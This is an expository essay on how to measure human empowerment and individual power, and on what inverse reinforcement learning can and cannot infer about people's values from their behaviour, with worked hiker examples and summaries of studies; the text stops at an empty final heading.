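When every action has a single certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. Suppose an agent is in an empty room five squares by five. At each step it can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay put, and if it walks into a wall it stays where it is. From the centre it can reach five squares in one step, including the one it is on, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. From a corner it can reach three, which gives 1.58 bits. In two steps, it can reach 13 squares from the centre (3.70 bits) and six from the corner (2.58 bits).

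Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for a ten-by-ten maze. Salge and colleagues report that, over five steps, it ranged from 3.46 bits in the most confined places, where 11 squares were reachable, to 5.52 bits in the most open ones, where 46 were.

Now suppose the floor in the centre is slippery. The agent lands on the square it meant to reach 60% of the time and on each of the other four 10% of the time. If it picks each move equally often, the uncertainty about where it will end up is still 2.32 bits, but 1.77 bits remain when its move is known. Its empowerment is the difference, 0.55 bits. That is much less than in a dry corner, although the agent can still end up on any of five squares.

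### How to compute it

For small problems like these, researchers use an algorithm that Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published independently in 1972. It first gives every action the same probability. It then calculates how far each action's outcomes differ from the average over all actions, raises the probability of the distinctive actions, lowers that of the others, and repeats until the result barely changes. In the example with 100 actions, the odd action's outcome starts with a probability of 1 in 100, so the algorithm multiplies that action's weight by 100. Rescaling then gives the odd action a probability of one half, which is the correct answer after only one round.

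Channel capacity is hard to compute because the number of possible action sequences grows rapidly with their length. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls channel capacity "notoriously expensive to compute", and researchers usually approximate it.

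One approach is to train a neural network to guess the action from the outcome. Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende brought this approach to reinforcement learning in 2015. If the network guesses well, the outcome must contain a good deal of information about the action. Researchers call the resulting estimate a variational lower bound, because no network can extract more information than the outcome contains. The estimate can be far too low if the network guesses poorly. On the slippery floor, a network that always assigned 90% probability to the agent having landed where it meant to would give an estimate of only 0.10 bits, when the true value is 0.55.

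For robots and other systems that move continuously, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) assume in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* that small pushes have proportional effects. They then divide a limited amount of effort among the directions where pushing has the most effect.

### What the designer must decide first

To compute empowerment, a designer must choose a horizon, the number of steps to look ahead. With one step, an agent in the middle of a tiny cell scores the same as one in an open field. With 100 steps, an agent in the ten-by-ten maze can reach every square from every other, so its empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere and it has no reason to prefer one place to another. Salge and colleagues call this problem of being able to do everything from anywhere the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods."

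The designer must also decide whether the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance (open loop) or can adjust after seeing the result of each step (closed loop). This makes no difference on a dry floor, but on a slippery one, an agent that sees it has slid east can correct for it, so the closed-loop figure can be higher.

The most important choice in measuring control is what to count as an outcome. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand is different from turning it with the right. The two actions have the same outcome if only the visible page counts, but different outcomes if the feeling in each hand counts. Klyubin and colleagues count whatever the agent's own sensors detect.

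The choice of sensors then determines what counts as control. In one of their experiments, an agent could push a box around a room. When its sensors reported only its own position, every square had the same empowerment. When the researchers added the box's position, empowerment rose near the box, although the agent could do nothing new. Shah and colleagues represent this choice in their equations with a matrix that selects which parts of the future the agent is trying to control.

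For a person, the decision about which outcomes to count can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose the hiker has 12 light bulbs at home, and an app can set each of them to any of 16 colours. That gives the hiker 48 bits of control, while being able to reach any one of eight hilltops gives only 3. A designer who thinks the hills matter more than the bulbs has to leave the bulbs out, or group their colours together, before the calculation starts. The list of outcomes therefore already contains a judgement about which differences are worth having, even though empowerment needs no reward function and has a reputation for being free of assumptions about what an agent wants.

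### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make part of that judgement explicit. They argue that power has to do with attaining goals, which do not appear anywhere in the definition of empowerment. Their measure, individual power, starts from a list of goals that a person might have. For each goal g it takes C(s, g), the chance that the person would attain the goal from situation s if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. If the discount factor is 0.9, for instance, a goal that the person is sure to reach in three steps counts as 0.9³, or 0.73. Individual power is then

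I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which favours reliability, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Ignoring delay, someone who can be sure of reaching either of two summits has log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. Someone who could try for any of four summits with a 50% chance of success has log₂(4 × 0.25), or 0 bits. With an exponent of 1, the two people would have come out equal.

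Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a set of axioms. One is that adding an unreachable goal to the list doesn't change the measure. Another is that the measure treats all goals alike, so it depends only on how many goals a person can attain and how reliably.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how much empowerment and individual power can differ. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three moves. In one version, they can flip one of seven switches or do nothing at each move, but none of this brings any goal closer. With eight options at each of three moves, they have 9 bits of empowerment. In the other version, the switches don't work, but the person can attain whichever goal they like. Their empowerment is only 3.70 bits. Individual power ranks the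 second version higher, because it is 2 bits when the person can attain all four goals and has no finite value when they can attain none.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues designed this example to make the measures differ, so they also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations in each. Every outcome was a possible goal, which removed the problem of useless switches. Empowerment and individual power still ranked only about four in five pairs of situations in the same order.

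The measures also differ in that empowerment depends on controllability, while individual power depends on attainability and so counts good things that would have happened anyway. This difference matters for whether people value what they can control. In the hiker example, Saturday's sunshine was 95% likely whatever the hiker did, and the hiker had a 30% chance of reaching the ridge, but only by handcycle. The sunshine adds nothing to the hiker's empowerment because no action affects it, while the choice of whether to try for the ridge adds about 0.18 bits. In the sum for individual power, with an exponent of 2, the sunshine adds 0.90 and the ridge 0.09.

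Individual power can also account for what a person doesn't know, because it relies on a model of how they would pursue each goal. A hiker who has never heard of handcycles would not get to the ridge, so this gap in their knowledge lowers their individual power but does not change their empowerment.

Somebody still has to write the list of goals. If it includes every possible arrangement of coloured bulbs, the bulbs are worth 48 bits again. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw up lists from what large language models have learned about the goals people generally have, without asking about any particular person. That seems a reasonable place to start, but such a list would reflect what people write about wanting, which may differ from what they want.

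### Counting options

Economists arrived at a similar measure differently. In 1990, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu proposed three axioms for ranking menus of options by the freedom of choice they offer. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, since they offer no choice. A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

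Together these axioms leave only one possible ranking, by the number of options. A menu of tea alone ranks equal to a menu of coffee alone. If we add milk to both, the two menus must still rank equal, and repeating such steps shows that any two menus of the same length rank equal. When each option leads with certainty to a different outcome, empowerment ranks menus the same way, because it is then the logarithm of the number of options, which increases with that number.

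Few people find this ranking satisfactory, and the objections to it also apply to empowerment. The ranking counts a choice between a red car and a blue car as equal to a choice between a car and a train. Amartya Sen objected that it treats three dreadful options as giving a person as much freedom as three excellent ones. Individual power also ignores how good the options are, since its axioms treat all goals alike. Avoiding this problem requires judging which options are better, which the measures were meant to make unnecessary.

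### An alchemy game

People might seek empowerment whether or not it is a good measure of freedom. Salge and colleagues suggest that evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising their empowerment when they have no specific goal. They present this as a hypothesis and say the evidence is not yet conclusive. They also warn that empowerment was not designed to guide exploration. An agent uses it to choose between situations once it knows how its surroundings work, which an explorer is still learning.

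The largest test of something like this hypothesis on people is nevertheless about exploration. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed three weeks of play by 29,493 people in Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements two at a time to make new ones. Fire and earth make lava, and lava and sea make primordial soup. There are 720 elements to find, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations make anything. The players were not paid. Together they made 4,691,033 attempts, and the average player made 158 attempts and found 51 elements.

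Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements that a player could make with it. Combining life with clay makes "human", which leads to 83 others, so it is more empowering than combining life with space, which makes "alien" and leads to only one. This measure is closer to Pattanaik and Xu's counting than to channel capacity, and it counts only elements one step past the new one.

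Players don't know which elements will combine, so the researchers had to estimate what a sensible person would guess. They trained neural networks on the meanings of the elements' names and on part of the game's true combinations, then had the networks predict the rest. A combination's value depended on how likely it was to work and on how many further elements its result would probably lead to.

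They then compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead. Empowerment predicted people's choices with a regression coefficient of 0.38. A rival model, in which people prefer elements they have rarely used, had a coefficient of 0.22. Recency was a stronger influence than either, at 1.76. Players often reused the elements they had just tried, partly because failed elements stayed in the playing area. When the researchers took recency into account, the coefficient for empowerment was 0.40.

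Much of this effect could come from players simply wanting their combinations to work. A failed combination gives them nothing new to combine, so players with this simpler motive will also seem to seek empowerment. Brändle and colleagues therefore compared successful attempts only with alternatives that would also have succeeded, and failures only with failures. Empowerment still predicted people's choices, but the coefficient was 0.08. This analysis used the true combinations instead of the networks' guesses, so its coefficient is not strictly comparable with the original one. Still, it looks as if most of the original effect came from wanting combinations to succeed. With over four million attempts, even a very small effect would be statistically significant.

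Other results are harder to explain as a desire for success. Players were more likely to continue after finding elements that led to many others, and more likely to stop after successes that led to few. They also tended to use empowering elements as soon as they made them.

The researchers then recruited 97 people to play a smaller version of the game and 98 to play a version with the same structure but scrambled pictures and nonsense names. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 with meaningful names and −0.05 with nonsense names, so the attraction disappeared when the names were meaningless. This makes sense if people use what they know about the world to judge what an element will lead to. It also shows that people can only seek the empowerment they perceive, since both versions offered the same possibilities.

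None of this establishes that players wanted options for their own sake. In the smaller games, the researchers paid 10 cents for each new element, so players could earn more from an element that led to many others. The original game didn't pay players, but its goal is to make new elements, and "human" is a good way to make more of them. Researchers could test this by telling players that they had one attempt left. Someone who wanted options only for what they lead to would stop caring whether the last element was empowering. Brändle's players could go on for as long as they liked, so we can't tell from their data whether they wanted options for their own sake.

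### Children, adults and machines

More recent studies have looked for the same tendency in children. In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), children and adults learned about machines that differed in whether a person could control their effects. When asked to choose a machine to "make things bigger", 73% of the children and 80% of the adults picked the one that controlled size. This is some evidence that children recognise control and know when to use it, but they were choosing a machine to meet a goal the researchers had set, so the result doesn't show that they seek control for its own sake.

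When they could decide what to play with, both groups shifted towards a machine whose effects varied at random. Like the lift that goes to a random floor, such a machine offers plenty of variety but no empowerment, so people who wanted only empowerment would have had no reason to find it more appealing in play. Perhaps they were curious about whether it was really random, or they like surprises.

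One would expect a good explorer to have such mixed motives. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compares three rewards for artificial agents: novelty, for reaching unfamiliar situations; information gain, for learning how the world works; and empowerment. An agent needs a model of what its actions do before it can compute its empowerment, so some curiosity has to come first. But *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) proves that an agent rewarded for surprising observations can keep watching a random display after it has nothing left to learn from it. Empowerment doesn't reward watching the display, because the agent's actions don't determine what it shows.

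In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) compared all three motives in one setting. They had 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults play Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft in which players gather food and materials, make tools and fight off monsters. Participants could play for up to 20 minutes, without being given a goal or shown a score. The researchers recorded how much of the game each person discovered. They also trained artificial agents in the game, rewarding some for visiting varied situations and others for novelty.

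Adults explored further than either kind of agent, although each agent had a million steps of practice. Adults who discovered more also scored higher on the variety of situations they reached, on information gain and on empowerment. Children who discovered more scored higher on variety and empowerment but not on information gain, perhaps because children tried many actions that had no effect. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may guide people early on and empowerment later.

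The researchers' way of measuring empowerment makes it hard to conclude that people were seeking it. They used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to estimate empowerment in each situation from the results of the player's actions there, then added up the estimates. A player who reached more situations and tried more actions in them would tend to get a higher total, whatever their reason, so some correlation between exploring and empowerment was almost guaranteed. The researchers did not train any agents to seek empowerment, because computing it would have taken too long, so they had no example of how a player with that motive would behave.

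They also had to decide what counted as an outcome. They included what was directly in front of the player, what the player was carrying, and any improvement in health, food, water or energy. They left out movement and small differences in scenery, such as the exact position of a tree. Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that the results are sensitive to these choices. The choices are sensible, but they rely on the researchers knowing that a player is likely to care about a pickaxe and unlikely to care about the position of a tree.

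### Options and ends

Even if future experiments showed that people exploring a new environment seek control for its own sake, it would not follow that they value the things they can control. A player who makes the element "human" because it leads to 83 other elements may have no interest in most of them. Similarly, someone who buys a corkscrew may not like every wine it can open, and may not like wine at all if they are expecting guests.

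Empowerment doesn't capture such differences, because it depends only on how many outcomes a person can bring about and how reliably. It would be the same if every outcome were unpleasant. A learner that saw people collecting options could reasonably infer that they wanted to be able to choose. If it also raised its estimate of how much they wanted each option, it would be making a mistake that grows with the number of options. Suppose the hiker's new handcycle can handle 40 trails. The hiker may have bought it for one particular trail, or because they don't yet know which trails they will like. In either case, most of the 40 could close and the hiker wouldn't mind.

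## What can behaviour reveal about values a person cannot act on?

Suppose a learner has a complete record of what the hiker did last year and has to infer how much the hiker values sunny weekends, the view from the ridge and singing in the choir. The hiker has no control over the weather, a little over whether they reach the ridge, and a lot over whether they get to choir practice. The record will contain a lot of evidence about how much they value the choir, much less about the view and, under fairly ordinary assumptions, none about the sunshine.

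### Why uncontrollable rewards cancel

Suppose the hiker can spend Saturday at choir practice, which is worth 3 to them, or on a handcycle trip, which is worth 4. There is a 95% chance of sunshine whichever they choose, and sunshine is worth some unknown amount w in itself. Saturday is then worth 3 + 0.95w with the choir and 4 + 0.95w on the handcycle. The trip is better by 1 whatever w is, so the hiker goes cycling whether they love sunshine or hate it.

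The same is true of long sequences of decisions, as Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen showed in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They split the state of the world into two parts. The exogenous part, x, changes regardless of what the person does, as the weather does. The rest, e, can respond to the person's actions and may also depend on x. They assumed that the reward is the sum of a term that depends only on x and a term that can depend on everything, including the action a. If V(e, x; h) is the most reward the person can expect with h steps left, then

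V(e, x; h) = V_exo(x; h) + V_end(e, x; h)

The proof works backwards from the last step. With one step left, the person picks the action that maximises r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a). The action doesn't appear in the first term, so that term makes no difference to the choice. Now suppose the split holds with h − 1 steps left. With h steps left, the person picks the action that maximises

r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a) + γE[V_exo(x′; h − 1)] + γE[V_end(e′, x′; h − 1)]

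where γ is a discount for delay and E is an average over what might happen next. The action doesn't affect x′, so the term containing V_exo is the same for every action, as r_exo(x) is. Together these two terms make up V_exo(x; h), and the best choice of action for the other two gives V_end(e, x; h). The split therefore holds for h steps, and so for any number of steps, and the best action never depends on the exogenous reward.

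Dietterich and colleagues wanted to speed up reinforcement learning. In their example, an algorithm tunes a mobile phone network whose performance depends heavily on how many customers are using it. The algorithm learns faster if it ignores the part of the reward that it can't affect. The same result is a problem for value learning, because if the best action is the same for every possible exogenous reward, observing that action can't help a learner choose between those rewards. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood p(D | r) is equal for all the candidates, so the learner's posterior is the same as its prior.

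The result also holds for people who sometimes choose the worse option. In the standard model, which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes for both machine learning and economics, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. Adding the same amount to every action's value multiplies all the exponentials by the same number, so the probabilities don't change. With the values above, the hiker would go cycling on about 73% of Saturdays, however much they liked sunshine.

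The two rewards must simply add together. Rain also makes trails muddy, and a hiker who goes out only on dry days reveals that they dislike hiking in the rain, but not whether they would rather it were dry while they are indoors. The learner's prior must also treat the two rewards as independent. If it assumes that people who buy garden furniture tend to love sunshine, then buying a deckchair is evidence about w, but the learner must have got that assumption from somewhere else.

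*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a more general theorem, that expert behaviour identifies rewards only up to a "state-dependent potential", however much of it we observe. Suppose we assign a number to each situation. At every step, we add the number for the current situation to the person's reward and subtract the discounted number for the next one. Over time, these changes cancel except for the number for the starting situation, so the person would have no reason to act differently. Uncontrollable rewards are a special case. If the number is the total value the hiker can expect from sunshine, given today's weather, then the change to today's reward is, on average, the value of today's sunshine.

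Observing the person in different environments can reduce this ambiguity. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that a learner can apply what it infers to new environments without identifying the whole reward function, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the environments it has observed. But if the hiker can't affect the weather in any of those environments, the value of sunshine cancels out in all of them.

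This gap in the learner's knowledge is harmless as long as nobody can change the weather. An assistant that only helps the hiker choose among their own options never needs to know w. It would need to know w if the hiker gained some control over the weather, or if the AI controlled something the hiker did not. For example, a planning system that decided whether to dam a canyon would need to know how much people who never visit the canyon would mind.

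### When people have a little control

Most outcomes are neither fully controllable nor wholly beyond a person's influence. Suppose the view from the ridge is worth either 0 or 5 to the hiker, the learner considers these equally likely, and trying to get there costs 1. The chance that the hiker tries is the logistic function of c × v − 1:

p(try) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c × v − 1)))

Here v is what the view is worth, and c is perceived control, which is how much the hiker thinks trying would raise their chance of reaching it. The hiker stays at home.

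If perceived control is 0.8, a hiker who values the view at 5 has a net gain of 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 3 from trying and stays at home only 4.7% of the time. A hiker who values it at 0 has a net loss of 1 and stays at home 73.1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, seeing a hiker stay at home lowers the probability that they value the view at 5 from 50% to 4.7 / (4.7 + 73.1), or about 6%. If perceived control is 0.05, a hiker who values the view at 5 stays at home 67.9% of the time, nearly as often as one who values it at 0, so seeing a hiker stay at home lowers the probability only to 48%.

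| Perceived control | Probability that the view is worth 5, if the hiker stays at home | The same, if the hiker tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 48% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 65% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 6% | 78% |

A learner that is wrong about how much control the hiker perceives will misread the same weekend. If the hiker thinks they have almost no chance but the learner assumes a perceived control of 0.8, it will put the probability at 6% instead of 48%. The error grows with more observations. After ten such weekends, treated as separate decisions, a learner with the right figure would put the probability at 32%, while the mistaken one would put it at less than one in a billion.

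The opposite mistake seems less serious. If the hiker feels able to reach the ridge but finds it dull, a learner that assumes a perceived control of 0.05 will still be at 32% after ten weekends and may keep recommending handcycles. The recommendations are annoying, but the learner is still unsure and so has a reason to ask.

The learner also needs to know how much effort trying takes. If the effort is 4 instead of 1, a weekend at home with perceived control of 0.8 leaves the probability at 34%. Perceived control and value enter the formula only as a product, so someone with perceived control of 0.8 over an outcome worth 1 behaves exactly like someone with perceived control of 0.2 over an outcome worth 4, and the learner could not distinguish them however many weekends like these it observed.

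This calculation depends on what the person believes. A gambler who blows on the dice because they think it helps reveals that they want a six, even though blowing does nothing. If a hiker could reach the ridge by handcycle but has never heard of handcycles, staying at home doesn't show whether they want to get there.

### How people judge their control

If a learner could assume that people judge their control accurately, it would only need to know what they can actually control. Solomyak, Emanuel and Eldar (2025), in *The resource elasticity of control*, tested how accurately people judge their control, using an online treasure hunt with 514 participants across two studies. On each trip to an imaginary planet, people could buy one, two or three tickets for a vehicle that would take them to a treasure worth 150 coins, or 15 cents. The tickets cost 40, 60 or 80 coins. People who missed the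 vehicle or bought no ticket walked to the nearest place, which held the treasure 20% of the time.

On some planets one ticket was usually enough to get on board, on others people needed all three, and on others no number of tickets helped much. Participants had to work out which kind of planet they were on from where they ended up. They bought tickets more often on planets where they had more control, but bought extra tickets more often only where the extras made a large difference. So people learn how much control they have and whether spending more will get them more of it. Solomyak and colleagues call the second of these the elasticity of control. For example, a cyclist can get to work faster by pedalling harder, but a bus passenger who has paid the fare can do nothing more to get there sooner.

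But participants still bought tickets on 47% of their trips to the planets where control was low. At the prices above, a ticket is worth buying only if it gives more than a one-in-three chance of boarding. Solomyak and colleagues used a model to estimate how controllable each participant had expected planets to be before landing on any, and those with higher expectations spent more on the uncontrollable ones. The treasure paid everyone the same, so a learner that assumed everybody knew the odds would have concluded that these participants wanted it more, when they may only have been more optimistic about the odds.

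People's general belief that they have control was also nearly unrelated to their belief that spending more would give them more control. The two beliefs shared only 3% to 5% of their variance, so a learner would have to estimate them separately. The hiker may stay at home believing that only an expensive electric handcycle could reach the ridge, or believing that nothing could, but would have a reason to apply for a grant only in the first case.

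### Inferring beliefs and values together

If choices depend on beliefs as well as values, a learner could try to infer both. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an early system of this kind. It modelled many possible people, who differed in their preferences, their beliefs about which restaurants were open, how easily they gave in to temptation and how often they acted at random. It calculated how likely each was to take a given route through a small grid of streets, then used Bayes' rule to infer from an observed route what kind of person had probably taken it.

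In one example, somebody takes the long way round to a vegetarian cafe and passes a noodle shop that is shut. If they thought the noodle shop was open, they were probably hoping for noodles. If they knew it was shut, the route is equally likely whether they love noodles or hate them, and they may have gone that way to avoid being tempted by a doughnut shop. So even a learner that correctly infers what somebody believes may be unable to infer what they prefer.

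Evans and colleagues compared their system's inferences with human judgements. Given a person who chose the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once, the system assigned a 59% probability that they really preferred the cafe, and 54% of 50 human observers judged that they did. This is a weak test because the person was invented and had no real preference to infer. People may also be bad at guessing what others want but can't have, in which case a system that agreed with them would be wrong too. Evans and colleagues themselves called for a better standard than human judgement.

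Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, separated beliefs from values by starting with tasks whose goals were already known. If a learner knows what someone is trying to do, it can treat their odd actions as clues to what they think those actions will achieve. It can then use those beliefs to interpret what they do when their goal is unknown. The learner needs several tasks with known goals, because with only one it could explain anything the person did by supposing that they expected every action to lead straight to the goal.

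Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. They tended to crash, and played as though gravity were weaker than it was. Reddy and colleagues estimated the version of the game's physics under which the players' actions would have made sense, then had a program replace each action with one that would do what the player seemed to expect. Average agreement with the statement "I landed between the flags" rose from 1.92 to 4.00 on a seven-point scale.

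This shows that a learner can usefully infer people's beliefs about control from their behaviour, at least in a game. Reddy and colleagues also tried to infer an unknown reward, but only with simulated people. In those simulations, an algorithm that tried to learn beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than one that had learned the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues connect this result with Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's theoretical analysis of how hard it is to infer someone's rationality and preferences together from their behaviour.

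A learner could apply the same method to the hiker by watching them do things with an obvious purpose, such as catching a bus. It would learn how far they think they can get in ten minutes, but not necessarily what they think a handcycle can do on a hillside. The method also assumes that beliefs stay the same, and an afternoon trying a handcycle could change the hiker's beliefs completely.

Knowing what people are trying to do doesn't fully reveal their beliefs either. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) proves that an observer who knew the best action for every possible reward usually still couldn't work out the exact probabilities of each action's outcomes. When rewards can depend on the action as well as the situation, that observer could at least work out how much better one action is than another. This may be enough to predict the same decisions again, but not what would happen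 if the person did something else.

### Misjudging the options

A learner can also go wrong by assuming that a person considered options they did not. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

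Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in grids where a person wants to reach a goal and avoid lava. The simulated person picked the best route available, and a robot inferred the person's preferences while assuming a different set of routes. They then measured how much worse the robot did, by the person's own standards, than if it had known the real options. They ran 24 trials of each kind of mistake.

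| Options the robot assumed | Could the person take the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's, plus others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's, plus others | Yes | 0.00 |
| All of the person's, plus others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the person's, plus others | No | 2.06 |

When the best option really was available, the mistakes did little harm on average, and assuming too many options even helped slightly. The harm came when the person could not take the option they would have liked best, as in the hiker's case. The average of 2.06 reflects a few trials with very large losses, the worst 24.7, in which the robot inferred the opposite of the truth.

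Suppose the only two trails the hiker can manage run beside a motorway and through an industrial estate, and they pick the motorway because fewer lorries turn across the path. If the learner's list of options leaves out the industrial estate and wrongly includes a lake and a forest, the motorway is the noisiest place on it, and the learner may infer that the hiker enjoys traffic.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large set of options, because a robot that includes everything the person could have done is less likely to reach the opposite conclusion. The learner would then no longer infer that the hiker loves motorways, but it would still wrongly take their absence from the forest as a sign that they don't much like forests. Freedman and colleagues also suggest checking the options with the person, which seems more useful here. The hiker can probably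 say accurately whether they could reach the forest by bus or footpath, even if they have talked themselves out of wanting to go.

### Watching someone who is still learning

The cancellation proof assumes that people know what their actions do. Someone who is still finding out may reveal preferences about things they don't control, because they act for a while as though they did. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give an example with two actions and two fruits. In the extreme case, each action leads to an apple or a banana with equal probability, so a person who knew this would have no reason to prefer either action. But a person who likes apples and is still learning will tend to repeat an action that has just produced an apple and abandon one that has just produced a banana. An observer who sees both the actions and the fruit can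 tell which fruit the person likes from how their behaviour changes.

An AI that infers a person's preferences from behaviour has to know when the person is still learning. Giles and Chan simulated people learning to cross an icy grid, with 25 possible sets of preferences, so a blind guess had a 4% chance of being right. After 181 attempts, an observer that wrongly assumed the person had nothing left to learn gave the correct set a probability barely above 4%. An observer that knew the person was learning, but was wrong about how, usually did much better.

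Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove what an observer can and cannot learn in this situation. Their weaker assumption is that the person is a "no-regret" learner, meaning their average shortfall compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then predict the best choice well by assuming it is whatever the person did last. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person values the alternatives.

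The proof uses a person who always does the same thing. Suppose the hiker goes to the choir every week. They have no regrets if the choir is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, but they also have none if every option is worth the same. The observer sees identical behaviour in both cases, so whatever it guesses, it must be badly wrong in at least one of them, and the error never shrinks with time.

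Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a better result by assuming that people's choices settle into the standard pattern in which worse options are exponentially less likely. People's slips then become informative. If the hiker goes to the choir on 60% of free evenings, to the pub on 30% and nowhere on 10%, the observer can use those frequencies to infer how far apart the three options are in value, and its average error shrinks as evenings go by. This guarantee starts only once the person has tried every option at least once, so it can't apply to an evening on the ridge if the hiker has no way to get there.

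People's mistakes probably don't follow such a convenient pattern, either. A well-organised person who likes the pub only slightly less than the choir may still never go to the pub, because the choir meets on the same night. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't capture the limits of human rationality, and leave that for later work.

### How much events reveal about goals

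A theorem from November 2026 connects what an observer can learn to how much power a person has. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider a person who is pursuing one of several goals, and an observer who initially thinks all of them equally likely. The observer sees how the situation changes but not what the person does. Goal revelation is the number of bits that the observer learns, on average, about which goal the person was pursuing. They prove that

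floor set by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment

The floor comes from individual power, the measure based on how reliably a person could attain each goal. Suppose an observer guesses that the person wanted whatever they achieved. If people usually attain their goals, this guess is usually right, and Fano's inequality, a standard result, converts its error rate into a minimum number of bits that behaviour reveals about the person's goal. If there are four possible goals and the person is sure to attain whichever one they have, the floor is 2 bits, which is all there is to learn. If they would attain it only half of the time, the floor is about 0.21 bits, using an exponent of 1 in the formula for individual power. The floor holds only if no course of events satisfies two goals at once.

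Realised influence is the information that passes from the person's actions to events as they pursue their goals. Goal revelation can't exceed realised influence, because the person's goal affects events only through their actions. Realised influence can't exceed empowerment, which is the maximum of that information over every way the person could behave.

If a person has no influence on events, their empowerment is zero, and an observer can learn nothing about their goals from events. The upper end of the chain therefore contains something like the cancellation result. The lower end adds that people who can reliably get what they want necessarily reveal what it is. But neither high empowerment nor high revelation guarantees anything about the quantities below it, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a counterexample for each.

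In the toggle board example from the previous section, which has seven useless switches, the person has 9 bits of empowerment. The goal buttons don't work, so nothing happens whichever of the four goals the person pursues, and goal revelation is zero. In the version where the goal buttons work, there are only 13 possible courses of events, because the person can reach one of the four goals at the first, second or third move, or never reach any. Empowerment is therefore only log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits, but goal revelation is 2 bits, the maximum. An assistant that tried to maximise empowerment would choose the toggle board.

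The zero depends on the observer seeing only the results. Someone who could also see the buttons would know the goal from which dead button the person kept pressing. Failed attempts can therefore reveal a value that results do not, so an assistant that records what people try can learn more about their values than one that records only what they achieve. This advantage ends once the person realises that the buttons are dead and stops pressing them, because the actions then reveal no more than the results.

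In the other counterexample, a person has one of two goals, the lake or the ridge. A working interface gives them what they want 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. A scrambled interface swaps the outcomes, so a person who asks for the lake ends up at the ridge and vice versa, and they never get what they want. The floor is 0.53 bits for the working interface and zero for the scrambled one. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits for both, because an observer who knows about the swap can work out the goal just as well. An assistant that aimed only to make people's goals easy to read would therefore have no reason to prefer the working interface.

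Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also separate two reasons why an observer may fail to identify a goal. Different goals may lead to the same behaviour, or different behaviours may lead to the same events. In their simulations of random environments, the observer started with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal and learned about 0.50 bits on average. Of the remaining uncertainty, 1.69 bits came from different behaviours producing the same events and only 0.14 from different goals producing the same behaviour. Goals may be harder to identify when a person's values are blocked, because the person in these simulations had some chance of attaining every goal. A hiker who longs for the hills and a hiker who has lost interest may both go to choir practice, and then an observer can't distinguish them by watching the practice more closely.

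Designers could also apply a version of the theorem to records of how people use a real system. It needs only the rate at which people attain the goal they are pursuing and the rate at which they would attain it by chance. With four goals, if people attain the one they want 80% of the time and would attain it 25% of the time by chance, events must reveal at least 0.96 bits about which goal they want. But to calculate the first rate, someone has to know which goal each person was pursuing. Designers could therefore use this version to check how readable people's goals are once people have stated them, but not to discover a goal that nobody has mentioned.

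### Asking instead of watching

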